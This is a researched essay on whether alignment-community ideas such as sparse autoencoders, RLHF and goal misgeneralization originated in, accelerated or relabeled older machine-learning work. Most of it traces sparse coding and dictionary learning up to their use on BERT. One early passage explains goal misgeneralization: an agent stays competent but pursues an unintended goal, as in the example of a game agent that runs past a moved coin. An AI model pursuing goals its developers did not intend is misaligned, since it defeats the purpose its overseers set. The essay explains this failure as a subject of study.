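# Mainstream machine-learning precursors of ideas credited to the alignment community

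## What would count as originating, accelerating or relabeling an idea?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The alignment community consists of the researchers and groups whose stated motive is to keep advanced AI systems from pursuing unintended goals, whether they work in nonprofits, universities or the safety teams of AI companies. Its often-cited successes include sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside neural networks; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to fit chatbots to people's judgments of their answers; and goal misgeneralization, a way for a trained system to fail. Each is related to older mainstream research that people had pursued for years for other purposes. Judging whether the community originated these ideas, sped them up or merely renamed them requires a few technical basics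 and some agreement on terms.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by simple arithmetic. Training uses many examples to adjust the numbers that govern this arithmetic, so that the final output is right more often. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. A language model is a large network that takes in text and predicts what comes next.

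In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent picks its actions using a policy, now usually a neural network, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Any trained system may also undergo distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it processes later. This happens, for example, when a program trained on X-rays from one hospital's machines is installed at another hospital.

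### Three pairs of ideas

In the 1990s, vision researchers looked for a set of basic patterns from which they could rebuild any small patch of a photograph by adding up just a few. This approach is called sparse coding, and finding such a set in data is called dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder looks for one in the activations of a neural network. It is a small extra network that passes an activation through a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time, then tries to rebuild the original from those few. Researchers hope that each hidden unit will stand for something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a language. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on the insides of language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that promising results from the AI company Anthropic in 2023 inspired "a flurry of followup work", and add in the same sentence that sparse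 encoding had long interested language researchers, with examples from 2018 onward.

Preference-based reinforcement learning is designed for the many tasks where nobody knows how to write down a reward. Someone picks the better of two behaviors, and the system learns from these choices. Standard RLHF trains a second network, the reward model, to predict such judgments and uses its predictions as the reward for the system being trained. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind is usually credited with popularizing this method and turning deep reinforcement learning researchers toward human feedback. The idea is usually traced back to machine-learning work of the late 2000s and to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

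The last pair concerns failures that appear when conditions change. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass may learn to look for grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. A rule like this, which works only on data similar to the training data, is called a shortcut. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended, though that goal fitted its training perfectly. Suppose the coin in a training game always lies at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that has learned to run right will collect every coin. If the coin is moved, the agent still clears every obstacle but runs straight past the coin. The name spread in 2022 through a paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues and another by a team at DeepMind. Concern about alignment motivated both papers, and the alignment community's claim to the idea rests largely on them.

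### Where the alignment community begins and ends

Christiano is a central figure in the alignment community, but his career shows why that community is hard to separate from mainstream machine learning. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had done a PhD in learning theory, joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and ended up running its language model alignment team. Employer doesn't separate the two groups, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain all had alignment researchers working alongside colleagues who weren't motivated by alignment. Publication venue doesn't separate them either, since the 2017 paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

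In mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, the venue where work appeared was for a while a clue to which community had produced it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most of this work circulated on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many newcomers to the field came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that language models posed an existential risk. They then began to publish at the ordinary conferences, and researchers who had already been publishing there began to call their own work "mechanistic".

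A workable rule is to credit a piece of work to the alignment community if its lead authors have publicly given the control of advanced AI as their reason for doing it, or if it comes from a team that exists for that purpose. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead sort papers by their lead authors' networks and background. Under this rule the 2017 preference paper counts, whatever each coauthor's motive, because Christiano has described the work as groundwork for harder alignment problems. Anthropic's interpretability research counts, although the company also sells models. A language researcher who adopts the word "mechanistic" to join a conversation doesn't count for that reason alone. John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, is harder to place because alignment researchers have disagreed about whether he was motivated by safety or by the wish to make something useful.

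The rule favors the community in one respect, because it counts everything safety-minded people did, including work they might well have done anyway as ordinary machine-learning researchers.

### Three verdicts and the evidence for each

A work originates an idea if no earlier work has the same technical content. Checking this for a method means comparing its equations, loss function and algorithmic steps with those in earlier work. Checking it for a claim means comparing what the claim predicts and the conditions under which it holds. A single earlier paper with the same algorithm rules out origination, even if few people read it.

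It can be hard to say whether two people discovered the same idea. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery. Kuhn doubted that the discoverers had all found the same thing. He saw "the rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon put the theory together. With algorithms, the answer can also depend on how much detail the comparison includes. Two methods may match if the description is as loose as "both learn from what people prefer", but no two papers will match if it includes details as fine as the size of the network. A sensible standard is to count two methods as the same if a competent programmer could build the newer one from the older paper without inventing anything.

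Accelerating an idea means making it work, scale or spread earlier than it otherwise would have. A long gap after the older work, followed by a burst of activity after the newer work, suggests acceleration, but this pattern can mislead. Whitty describes a theorem on permutation groups that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979 and that other mathematicians used immediately. Most of it had already appeared in an 1870 treatise by Camille Jordan. The mathematician Peter Cameron thinks it was most likely neglected because it had little use until a much larger result, the classification of the finite simple groups, was available. In machine learning, the change that makes an older idea useful is often a bigger model or a faster chip, which was available to everyone. Judging acceleration therefore also requires knowing whether people outside the alignment community were close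 to the same result, which is still disputed for RLHF.

Relabeling an idea means giving it a new name without adding technical content. The test is whether people could do or predict anything after the new name appeared that they couldn't before. A new term has content of its own if it picks out a subset of the old cases in which a different remedy works or a different danger follows. It is a relabeling if someone can translate every sentence that uses it into the older vocabulary without losing anything. This happens outside AI as well. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) notes that some ideas in landmark papers had appeared elsewhere earlier or at the same time, perhaps under other names, and raises the question of why only one version became the landmark.

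An idea's method, application and name can each earn a different verdict. If somebody runs a decades-old algorithm on a kind of data nobody had tried and gives the result a new name, the application may be original even though the method is not. The new name isn't evidence either way. Moving an idea between fields is real work, but others may do it first. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study of evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 that tracked technical words new to the field, most of them borrowed from other fields. Of the 3,488 such words that stayed in use, 197 were introduced by more than one paper in the same year.

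### Why an earlier paper does not settle the credit

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. In 1961 Robert Merton proposed more generally that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. If he was right, we should expect almost any successful idea to have a precursor, so finding one is weak evidence that later researchers copied it or added nothing.

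Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that new findings often go unnoticed until someone digs them up or makes them again, and only then become part of what other scientists use. He compared the first version to a signal lost in noise, which somebody has to send again. The later discoverer didn't originate the idea but may have a good claim to having accelerated it.

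Multiple discovery can also count against the later discoverer. The LessWrong post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* argues that a discovery probably made little difference if others would soon have made it. Clancy notes that lists of famous coincidences show only that independent discovery is possible, and collects attempts to measure how often it happens. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, about 2.9% of proteins involved more than one team. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is *p* in each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 or 3%, that chance is still 54 to 67% after twenty years. On those figures, even a modest-looking contribution could bring an idea forward by decades.

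But those are rates for ordinary ideas, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited source, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old one. They grouped together papers that had displaced the same source. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who each recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s, make up one such group. Breakthroughs tended to come in groups, and a few sources gave rise to very many. The measure is looser than the test for origination above, since two papers can displace the same source with quite different ideas. Li and colleagues also leave room for acceleration. They think funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when a breakthrough comes, even if something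 like it was bound to come.

The yearly chance *p* therefore matters a great deal, and it varies with the number of people working on the problem. The average wait for a second discoverer is forty years if *p* is 2.5% and two years if it is 50%. Merton saw that *p* is hard to estimate, because records show who made a discovery but usually not how many others were working on the same problem and had not yet solved it.

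## How did sparse coding and dictionary learning work before they were used on neural networks?

Sparse coding started as a theory about vision. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, contains nerve cells called simple cells. Each one responds to a small part of the scene, and responds most strongly to bars and edges at a particular angle and to details of a particular size. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a *Nature* paper of June 1996, Olshausen and Field asked why the cells have this combination of properties, and proposed that they represent natural scenes with as few cells active at a time as possible.

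Several earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. This method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996) explained in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that it therefore misses lines and edges, which take at least three points to characterize. When applied to photographs, it produces patterns that spread over the whole image patch, most of which don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell.

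### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Olshausen and Field treated a patch of a photograph as a list *x* of brightness values and modeled it as *x* ≈ Φ*a*. The matrix Φ is the dictionary. Each of its columns is a basic pattern the size of the patch, and the code *a* lists how much of each pattern to add. They looked for the dictionary and codes that minimize

E = ‖*x* − Φ*a*‖² + λ Σ S(*a*ᵢ)

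The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. For S they tried |*a*|, log(1 + *a*²) and −exp(−*a*²), with similar results. All three penalize activity spread over many coefficients more than activity concentrated in a few. A colleague, George Harpur, pointed out to them that minimizing the two terms together finds the most probable code if coefficients are usually near zero and occasionally large.

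Both Φ and *a* are unknown, so the algorithm alternates between them. With the dictionary fixed, it adjusts the code for each patch until E stops falling. Then it holds the codes fixed and moves each column a small step in the direction of *a*ᵢ(*x* − Φ*a*), averaged over many patches. This shifts each active column toward what the reconstruction missed. The algorithm must also limit the columns' size, since E could otherwise keep falling as the columns grew and the coefficients shrank.

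In the *Nature* experiment, Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American Northwest. The patterns began as random noise and settled after about 400,000 patches, when nearly all of them were short, edge-like stripes at various positions, angles and sizes. The match to biology was good but rough, since the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field also ran the method on artificial images, each built from a few known patterns. It recovered those patterns even when they overlapped.

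Before the *Nature* paper, Horace Barlow had argued for economical codes of this general kind, and Field had suggested that natural images have sparse structure. The paper lists several other learning algorithms that rested on similar principles and seemed capable of producing the same result. Two other teams soon produced it, making it an example of what Robert Merton called multiple discovery.

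The dictionary in that experiment had 192 columns, or patterns, for patches of 256 pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied overcomplete dictionaries, which have more columns than the data has effective dimensions. Several patterns can then account for the same piece of an image, and the penalty leaves only the necessary ones active. A unit's response now depends on which other patterns are available, so it is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. Olshausen and Field offered this as an explanation for slight nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

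### Why a problem with too many unknowns has an answer

If the data has *n* numbers and the dictionary has *m* columns, with *m* larger than *n*, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many codes rebuild the data exactly. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad reviewed work on when the sparsest of these codes is unique and when a practical method can find it.

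Suppose a dictionary has three directions of length 1, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the data point is (1.2, 1.6). The data point can be written as 2 times the third direction, or as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The L1 norm of a code, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is 2.0 for the first of these codes and 2.8 for the second. Mixtures of the two codes have L1 norms in between, so minimizing the L1 norm selects the code that uses only the third direction. Minimizing the sum of squares instead selects a code that uses all three directions, with entries 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Its sum of squares is 2.0, compared with 4.0 for each of the other two codes. Sparse coding doesn't use a squared penalty because it spreads activity across the directions.

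A code with at most *k* nonzero entries is the only one that sparse if no 2*k* columns can cancel. If two different codes that sparse rebuilt the same data, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* columns that adds up to zero. In the plane, no two of the three directions cancel, but all three do, because 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second minus the third is zero. Codes with one active direction are therefore unique, but codes with two aren't. For example, if the data (1, 1) was made by adding the first two directions, minimizing the L1 norm returns a wrong code that is just as sparse as the true one. It uses 0.25 of the first direction and 1.25 of the third, for a total of 1.5 instead of 2.

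Minimizing the L1 norm might miss the sparsest code even when that code is unique. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gave a condition that guarantees recovery. It depends on the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns of length 1. L1 minimization recovers any code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries. In the plane example, μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so every code with a single active direction is recoverable.

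Guarantees based on coherence are cautious, covering only about √*n* nonzero entries when *n* and *m* are of similar size. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) used a condition that can cover many more. The restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number for which any combination of at most *s* columns has a squared length between 1 − δₛ and 1 + δₛ times the sum of its squared coefficients. When δₛ is small, the columns in every small set are nearly perpendicular. If δₛ + δ₂ₛ + δ₃ₛ is below 1, minimizing the L1 norm recovers every code with at most *s* nonzero entries. Their own theorem extends this to noisy data. Under a similar condition, the error in the code is at most a constant times the noise, and the constant is about 8.8 when δ₄ₛ is 1/5. Random columns meet the condition with overwhelming probability for *s*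 up to a constant times *n*/log(*m*/*n*).

This theory is called compressed sensing because it lets an engineer rebuild a long sparse signal from few measurements, for instance in medical imaging. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the plane, the sum of the three constants for *s* = 1 is 1.8, which is far too large to meet the conditions, but minimizing the L1 norm still recovers all three directions.

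A bigger difficulty for dictionary learning is that compressed sensing assumes the dictionary is known. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for neural activity in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). A learned dictionary may be the wrong one. The restricted isometry condition also covers every small subset of columns, so it is impractical to check for a dictionary with thousands of them. The theorems therefore explain why sparse recovery is possible in general, but they don't show that any particular learned dictionary is correct or meets the condition.

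### Algorithms for the code and the dictionary

Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large dictionary. *K-SVD*, by Aharon, Elad and colleagues, surveys the approximate methods researchers developed instead.

Matching pursuit, from the early 1990s, builds a code greedily. It computes the inner product of the data with every column, picks the column with the largest, subtracts that column's contribution and repeats this on what remains. For the data (1.2, 1.6), the inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the algorithm picks the third column and subtracts twice that column, which leaves no remainder. Greedy selection can also use more columns than necessary. For (1, 1), it first takes 1.4 of the third column and then needs small corrections from both of the others, so it uses all three columns when two would be enough. Orthogonal matching pursuit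 recalculates all the chosen coefficients after each pick and needs only two columns for the same data. Tropp's condition guarantees that this version also succeeds.

Basis pursuit minimizes the L1 norm instead of the number of nonzero entries. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks via convolutional sparse coding* notes that statisticians call essentially the same problem the lasso.

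A popular way to solve the version with a penalty is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). With the squared error halved for convenience, each step is

*a* ← shrink(*a* + Φᵀ(*x* − Φ*a*)/L, λ/L)

where Φᵀ is the transpose of the dictionary and L is a constant large enough to keep the steps stable. In words, the algorithm matches the unexplained part of the data against every column, adds the results to the code, and then moves every entry toward zero by λ/L, stopping at zero. On the data (1.2, 1.6), with λ = 0.1 and L = 2, the first step leaves all three directions active, at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. About a hundred steps later the code has settled at 0, 0 and 1.9. The missing 0.1 is a side effect of the L1 penalty, which pulls down the coefficients it keeps as well as the ones it removes.

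Other researchers improved the dictionary half of the alternation. Kjersti Engan and colleagues introduced the method of optimal directions, which directly calculates the best dictionary for the current codes instead of adjusting it in small steps as Olshausen and Field did. Aharon and colleagues started from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of K centers and then moves each center to the average of its points. They saw this as an extreme kind of sparse coding, with a single active direction whose coefficient is always 1. They generalized it to K-SVD, which allows several active directions and can find the codes with any pursuit method. K-SVD then updates the dictionary's columns one by one. For each column, it takes the examples whose codes use it, subtracts what the other columns contribute, and fits the remainder with the best single direction and its coefficients.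 Updating the coefficients together with the column speeds up convergence.

All of these methods have to solve an optimization problem for every new input, which is too slow for real-time object recognition. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network to predict the sparse code instead. The network had the structure of an iterative solver stopped after a few rounds, but it learned its matrices from examples. It could match the accuracy of a fast iterative solver with about a tenth of the computation. With only one round, such a network is a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold.

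### Sparse autoencoders before 2014

A sparse autoencoder learns a one-round encoder of this kind together with the dictionary. In the form now common in interpretability research, the encoder computes *a* = ReLU(W*x* + *b*), where W is a matrix of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the data as Φ*a*, usually plus its own bias. Training minimizes the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this with sparse coding. Both methods rebuild the data as a sparse sum of dictionary directions and trade reconstruction error against sparsity, but they differ in how they compute the code from the data.

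Andrew Ng taught the method at Stanford, and his 2011 lecture notes are titled *Sparse autoencoder*. His version used a smooth S-shaped threshold instead of ReLU, and a penalty that kept the average activity of each hidden unit near a small target such as 0.05. When he trained 100 hidden units on 10-by-10-pixel patches, they became detectors for edges at various positions and angles, much like the patterns of 1996.

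In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey dropped the sparsity penalty. Their k-sparse autoencoder keeps the *k* largest hidden activities for each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active units directly and avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. O'Neill and Klindt credit them with the "top-k" design that researchers revived for language models in 2024.

A competent programmer could build a modern sparse autoencoder from Ng's notes by replacing the threshold and penalty with others that were already widely used. By the test for origination, the method therefore predates its use in alignment research by more than a decade.

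Early sparse autoencoders were meant to learn features useful for recognition, not to explain a network that somebody else had trained. Around 2010, labeled images were scarce and deep networks were hard to train from a random start. Researchers therefore trained autoencoders on unlabeled data and used the hidden units as image features for a classifier, or used the learned weights as the starting point for a deeper network, a step called pretraining. Makhzani and Frey judged their method mainly by how well a classifier then recognized handwritten digits and photographs of toys. The largest effort came in 2012, when Quoc Le, Ng and colleagues trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder on ten million images with a thousand machines. They found individual units that responded to human faces or to cats, but they were asking what a network could learn without labels, and they too measured recognition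 accuracy.

The reason for pretraining soon weakened. Later in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network trained on 1.2 million labeled images, without pretraining. Larger labeled datasets, faster graphics chips and better training methods made learning image features with autoencoders seem unnecessary. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) described nearly all convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, as trained on labels. Researchers continued to use sparse coding in signal processing and neuroscience, and some language researchers tried it on word vectors.

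### What a single pass loses

An autoencoder is faster than matching pursuit but can be less accurate, as the three directions in the plane show. Suppose its encoder uses the dictionary's directions as weights, so that W = Φᵀ. For the data (1.2, 1.6), the three units then compute 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the same inner products with which matching pursuit begins. Matching pursuit next subtracts the third direction's contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the other two directions are not used. The autoencoder has no such step, and although a bias of −1.6 on every unit would reduce the two wrong outputs to zero, it would also reduce the correct one from 2.0 to 0.4.

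| How the code is found | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | Rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 norm | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| One pass, no bias | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) |
| One pass, bias −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |

Training could choose better weights, but none are right at every strength. Multiplying the third unit's weights by 1.8 restores the 2.0, but the unit then gives 0.2 instead of 1.0 for the data (0.6, 0.8). A unit whose output is correct for both weak and strong data can't have a bias. Without one, the third unit's total before the threshold must be zero or less for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it should be silent. But (0.6, 0.8) is a sum of positive amounts of those two directions, so its total is also zero or less, and the unit outputs zero for the direction it should detect.

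O'Neill and Klindt proved more generally that no one-pass encoder can recover the active directions and their strengths perfectly when there are more directions (*m*) than data dimensions (*n*), two or more directions can be active at once, and recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. A perfect encoder would have to turn on only the right unit for each direction alone and give the right strengths when two directions appear together. The encoder is linear before the threshold, so the totals for a pair are the sums of the totals for each direction. The strengths are therefore right only if neither direction changes the other's unit at all. The encoder would then have to carry *m* independent values through data with only *n* dimensions, which is impossible. O'Neill and Klindt call the resulting shortfall the amortization gap.

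The theorem shows that the gap exists but not how large it is. They measured it on artificial data with 16 directions, 8 dimensions and 3 directions active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from full sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the autoencoder's did. Sparse coding stayed ahead in nearly all the other settings they tried. These were plain autoencoders with an L1 penalty, so the gap could be smaller for top-k and other newer designs.

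Kim and colleagues had found a related contrast in images of charts. Sparse coding used 5 of its 128 dictionary elements to reconstruct one patch, while all 128 filters in a comparable autoencoder responded. Their autoencoder learned by removing noise from images and produced dense codes, so the comparison exaggerates how far a well-tuned sparse autoencoder would fall short of sparse coding.

The evidence from a real language model is more limited. O'Neill and Klindt used activations from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compare the usual encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer, but they didn't run full sparse coding. With about 40 of 16,896 directions active in each case, the extra layer modestly lowered the error, from 6.2% to 5.1% of the error from a constant guess. The directions were about equally easy to interpret, judging by how well GPT-4 could predict from short descriptions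 when they would be active. Some interpretability researchers prefer the usual encoder anyway, because a stronger one might find features that the network itself can't use.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the standard autoencoder's one-pass encoder with a fixed number of rounds of matching pursuit. On artificial data in which concepts form a tree, with general concepts above specific ones, this version preserved both the similarities within each level and the separation between levels, while the standard autoencoders distorted them.

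## Who first took apart the representations of language models with a learned dictionary?

Researchers first applied dictionary learning to language in the mid-2010s, starting with word vectors. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these lists from large amounts of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The vectors were useful for many tasks, but nobody could say what the 150th number in the list for "apple" measured.

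### Word vectors as sums of meanings

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Manaal Faruqui and colleagues treated word vectors as Olshausen and Field had treated patches of photographs. They described each pre-trained vector as a weighted sum of basis vectors, using more basis vectors than the original vector had dimensions and an L1 penalty to make the weights sparse. A variant converted these sparse codes to zeros and ones. They measured interpretability with a word intrusion test, in which judges saw the highest-scoring words on one dimension mixed with one low-scoring word and tried to pick the odd one out. Judges could do this reliably only if the other words had something recognizable in common. They succeeded more often with the sparse codes than with the original vectors.

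In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (posted in 2016, published in 2018), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered an explanation for why a word vector should be a sum of parts. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it gets only one vector. Under their mathematical model of how text is generated, that vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had. They tested this by merging two unrelated words into one artificial word and relearning the vectors. The new word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors.

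Arora and colleagues then used K-SVD to learn about 2,000 directions, allowing each word at most five. Their test was stricter than word intrusion because it had right answers. They presented a word with 20 descriptions of senses, most of them for other words, and asked which ones fitted. Choosing with the learned directions worked about as well as asking non-native English speakers.

In 2018, *SPINE*, by Anant Subramanian and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors easier to interpret, about five years before the technique became popular in alignment research. The network had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and learned to rebuild each word vector from a slightly noisy copy. One penalty limited the average activity of each unit, much as in Andrew Ng's lecture notes, and another pushed activities toward either zero or one. In word intrusion tests, judges did far better with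 these units than with the original vectors or with codes made by Faruqui's method. But the input was a fixed table with one vector per word, not the changing activations of a running network.

Juexiao Zhang, Yubei Chen, Brian Cheung and Bruno Olshausen returned to sparse coding in *Word Embedding Visualization via Dictionary Learning* (2019). They named each direction by reading the words that used it most, a method that relies more on personal judgment than a word intrusion test does. A typical result breaks "apple" down into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and 0.42 "other". The four named parts fit the word, but the largest part is unnamed.

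### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Two years later, Chen and Olshausen moved on to a full language model. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. BERT is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It starts with a vector for each word and revises it layer by layer using the surrounding words, so "left" ends up with different vectors in "he left the room" and "his left hand". Yann LeCun, the fourth author, had worked on fast approximations to sparse coding in 2010.

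Yun and colleagues were dissatisfied with probes, the standard tool of the time. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something they have already labeled, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Yun and colleagues objected that researchers can use a probe only to confirm structure they thought of in advance. With a dictionary learned without labels, they might find structure they didn't expect.

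Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Yun and colleagues reasoned that the vector at any layer should then be a sum of contributions from all the layers below, and so learned a single dictionary for the whole 12-layer model. They assumed that each vector *x*, with 768 numbers, has the form

*x* = Φα + ε, with no entry of α below zero

where Φ is the dictionary, α is a sparse code and ε is a small amount of noise. They called the columns of Φ transformer factors. Ruling out negative entries means that a factor can be present or absent but never present in reverse, which makes it easier to name.

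Training used the classic method of alternating between codes and dictionary, with one dictionary step per batch of 200 word vectors. The program found the codes with FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA, using 1,000 iterations where about 300 would usually have been enough. It gave common words such as "the" less weight so that they would not dominate. The run took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one gaming graphics card. credwood, who adapted the code, writes in the blog post *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the program in practice collected vectors from every other layer.

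To interpret a factor, Yun and colleagues collected the 1,000 word vectors that used it most at a given layer and read the surrounding texts. They did the same with BERT's 768 raw coordinates and found nothing meaningful. When a factor seemed to depend on a long stretch of text, they hid words at random, recorded how the factor's activity changed, and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each word mattered.

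They also averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients of a factor at each layer and plotted the averages as a curve to show where in the network the factor emerges. Factors whose curves peaked early usually corresponded to one meaning of one word. Those peaking after layer 6 corresponded to patterns in phrases or longer passages. One factor responded to measurements repeated in another unit, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 texts contained such a conversion at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another factor responded to passages that repeat themselves, whatever the repeated words were, and a third to the opening lines of biographies. The curves couldn't separate phrase-level factors from those that span longer passages, so the researchers sorted these by hand.

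### How well the factors matched their labels

The best numerical evidence concerns factor 30, which Yun and colleagues labeled as the verb "left" in the sense of leaving. They took sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English with each word's part of speech marked by hand. At the input to the network, the factor was about equally active for the verb and for other uses, but by layer 4 its activity nearly separated them. Yun and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which here amounts to choosing a cutoff on a single number, and compared its F1 score with those of two part-of-speech taggers. The F1 score combines precision, the share of claimed verbs that were verbs, with recall, the share of actual verbs found.

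| Method for deciding whether "left" is a verb | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT, retrained for part-of-speech tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Logistic regression on factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

It's impressive that one number from a dictionary learned without labels does as well as a retrained BERT. But the lead of 0.2 points means little, because it comes from one word that the researchers picked after seeing the factor, while the taggers had to handle every word in the language. The Brown labels also don't distinguish between senses of a verb, only between verbs and other parts of speech. The top texts for factor 30 include a man who "left everything to his son" and a government that left thousands unemployed, so the factor seems to track the verb in general, not just departures.

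Other labels were looser. The preprint described all the top words in its low-level examples as having a single sense. In the version presented at a workshop in June 2021, Yun and colleagues changed this to "nearly all" and pointed out a rare exception, a "light-brown" car among the texts for the noun "light". Such exceptions were not very rare. Only 6 of the 15 texts listed for factor 16, which they labeled as "Park" used as a personal name, refer to a person. The rest include the band Linkin Park, a theme park and the Central Park Zoo. The workshop paper acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking, and the team built a website where readers could inspect factors.

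Yun and colleagues also tested a factor on sentences they wrote or altered. Factor 35 was supposed to detect several adjectives in a row, and its activity was 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Different enthusiastic adjectives gave 9.2, negative ones 8.2, and an unrelated sentence 0. They took this as confirmation. But neutral words such as "natural" and "electronic" lowered the activity to 6.2, while deleting the first three adjectives and keeping "thrilling" lowered it only to 7.8. If the factor detected only rows of adjectives, shortening the row should have lowered the activity more than using neutral words did. It probably responded partly to words of praise or blame.

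### Was the dictionary overcomplete?

The main technical dispute about this work is over the number of factors. Yun and colleagues wrote that a dictionary typically has more columns than the data has dimensions, "so that the representation is overcomplete". In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to popularize sparse autoencoders, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described Yun and colleagues' dictionary as undercomplete, with fewer columns than dimensions.

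The appendix gives the width of BERT's vectors (768), the penalty weight, the batch size and the number of steps, but not the dictionary size. The word "typically" describes the usual practice, not this experiment. The highest-numbered factor among the published examples is 386, so the dictionary had at least that many columns, which is consistent with either description. Bricken and colleagues don't give a size either, or explain their choice of word. Neither paper therefore supports the claim that Yun and colleagues used too few directions, or the claim that they used more than 768.

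The dictionary's size matters because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a dictionary with fewer than 768 columns could find interpretable directions in them but couldn't reveal more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues argue that having more columns than dimensions changes the problem fundamentally, because the code can then be recovered only if it is sparse.

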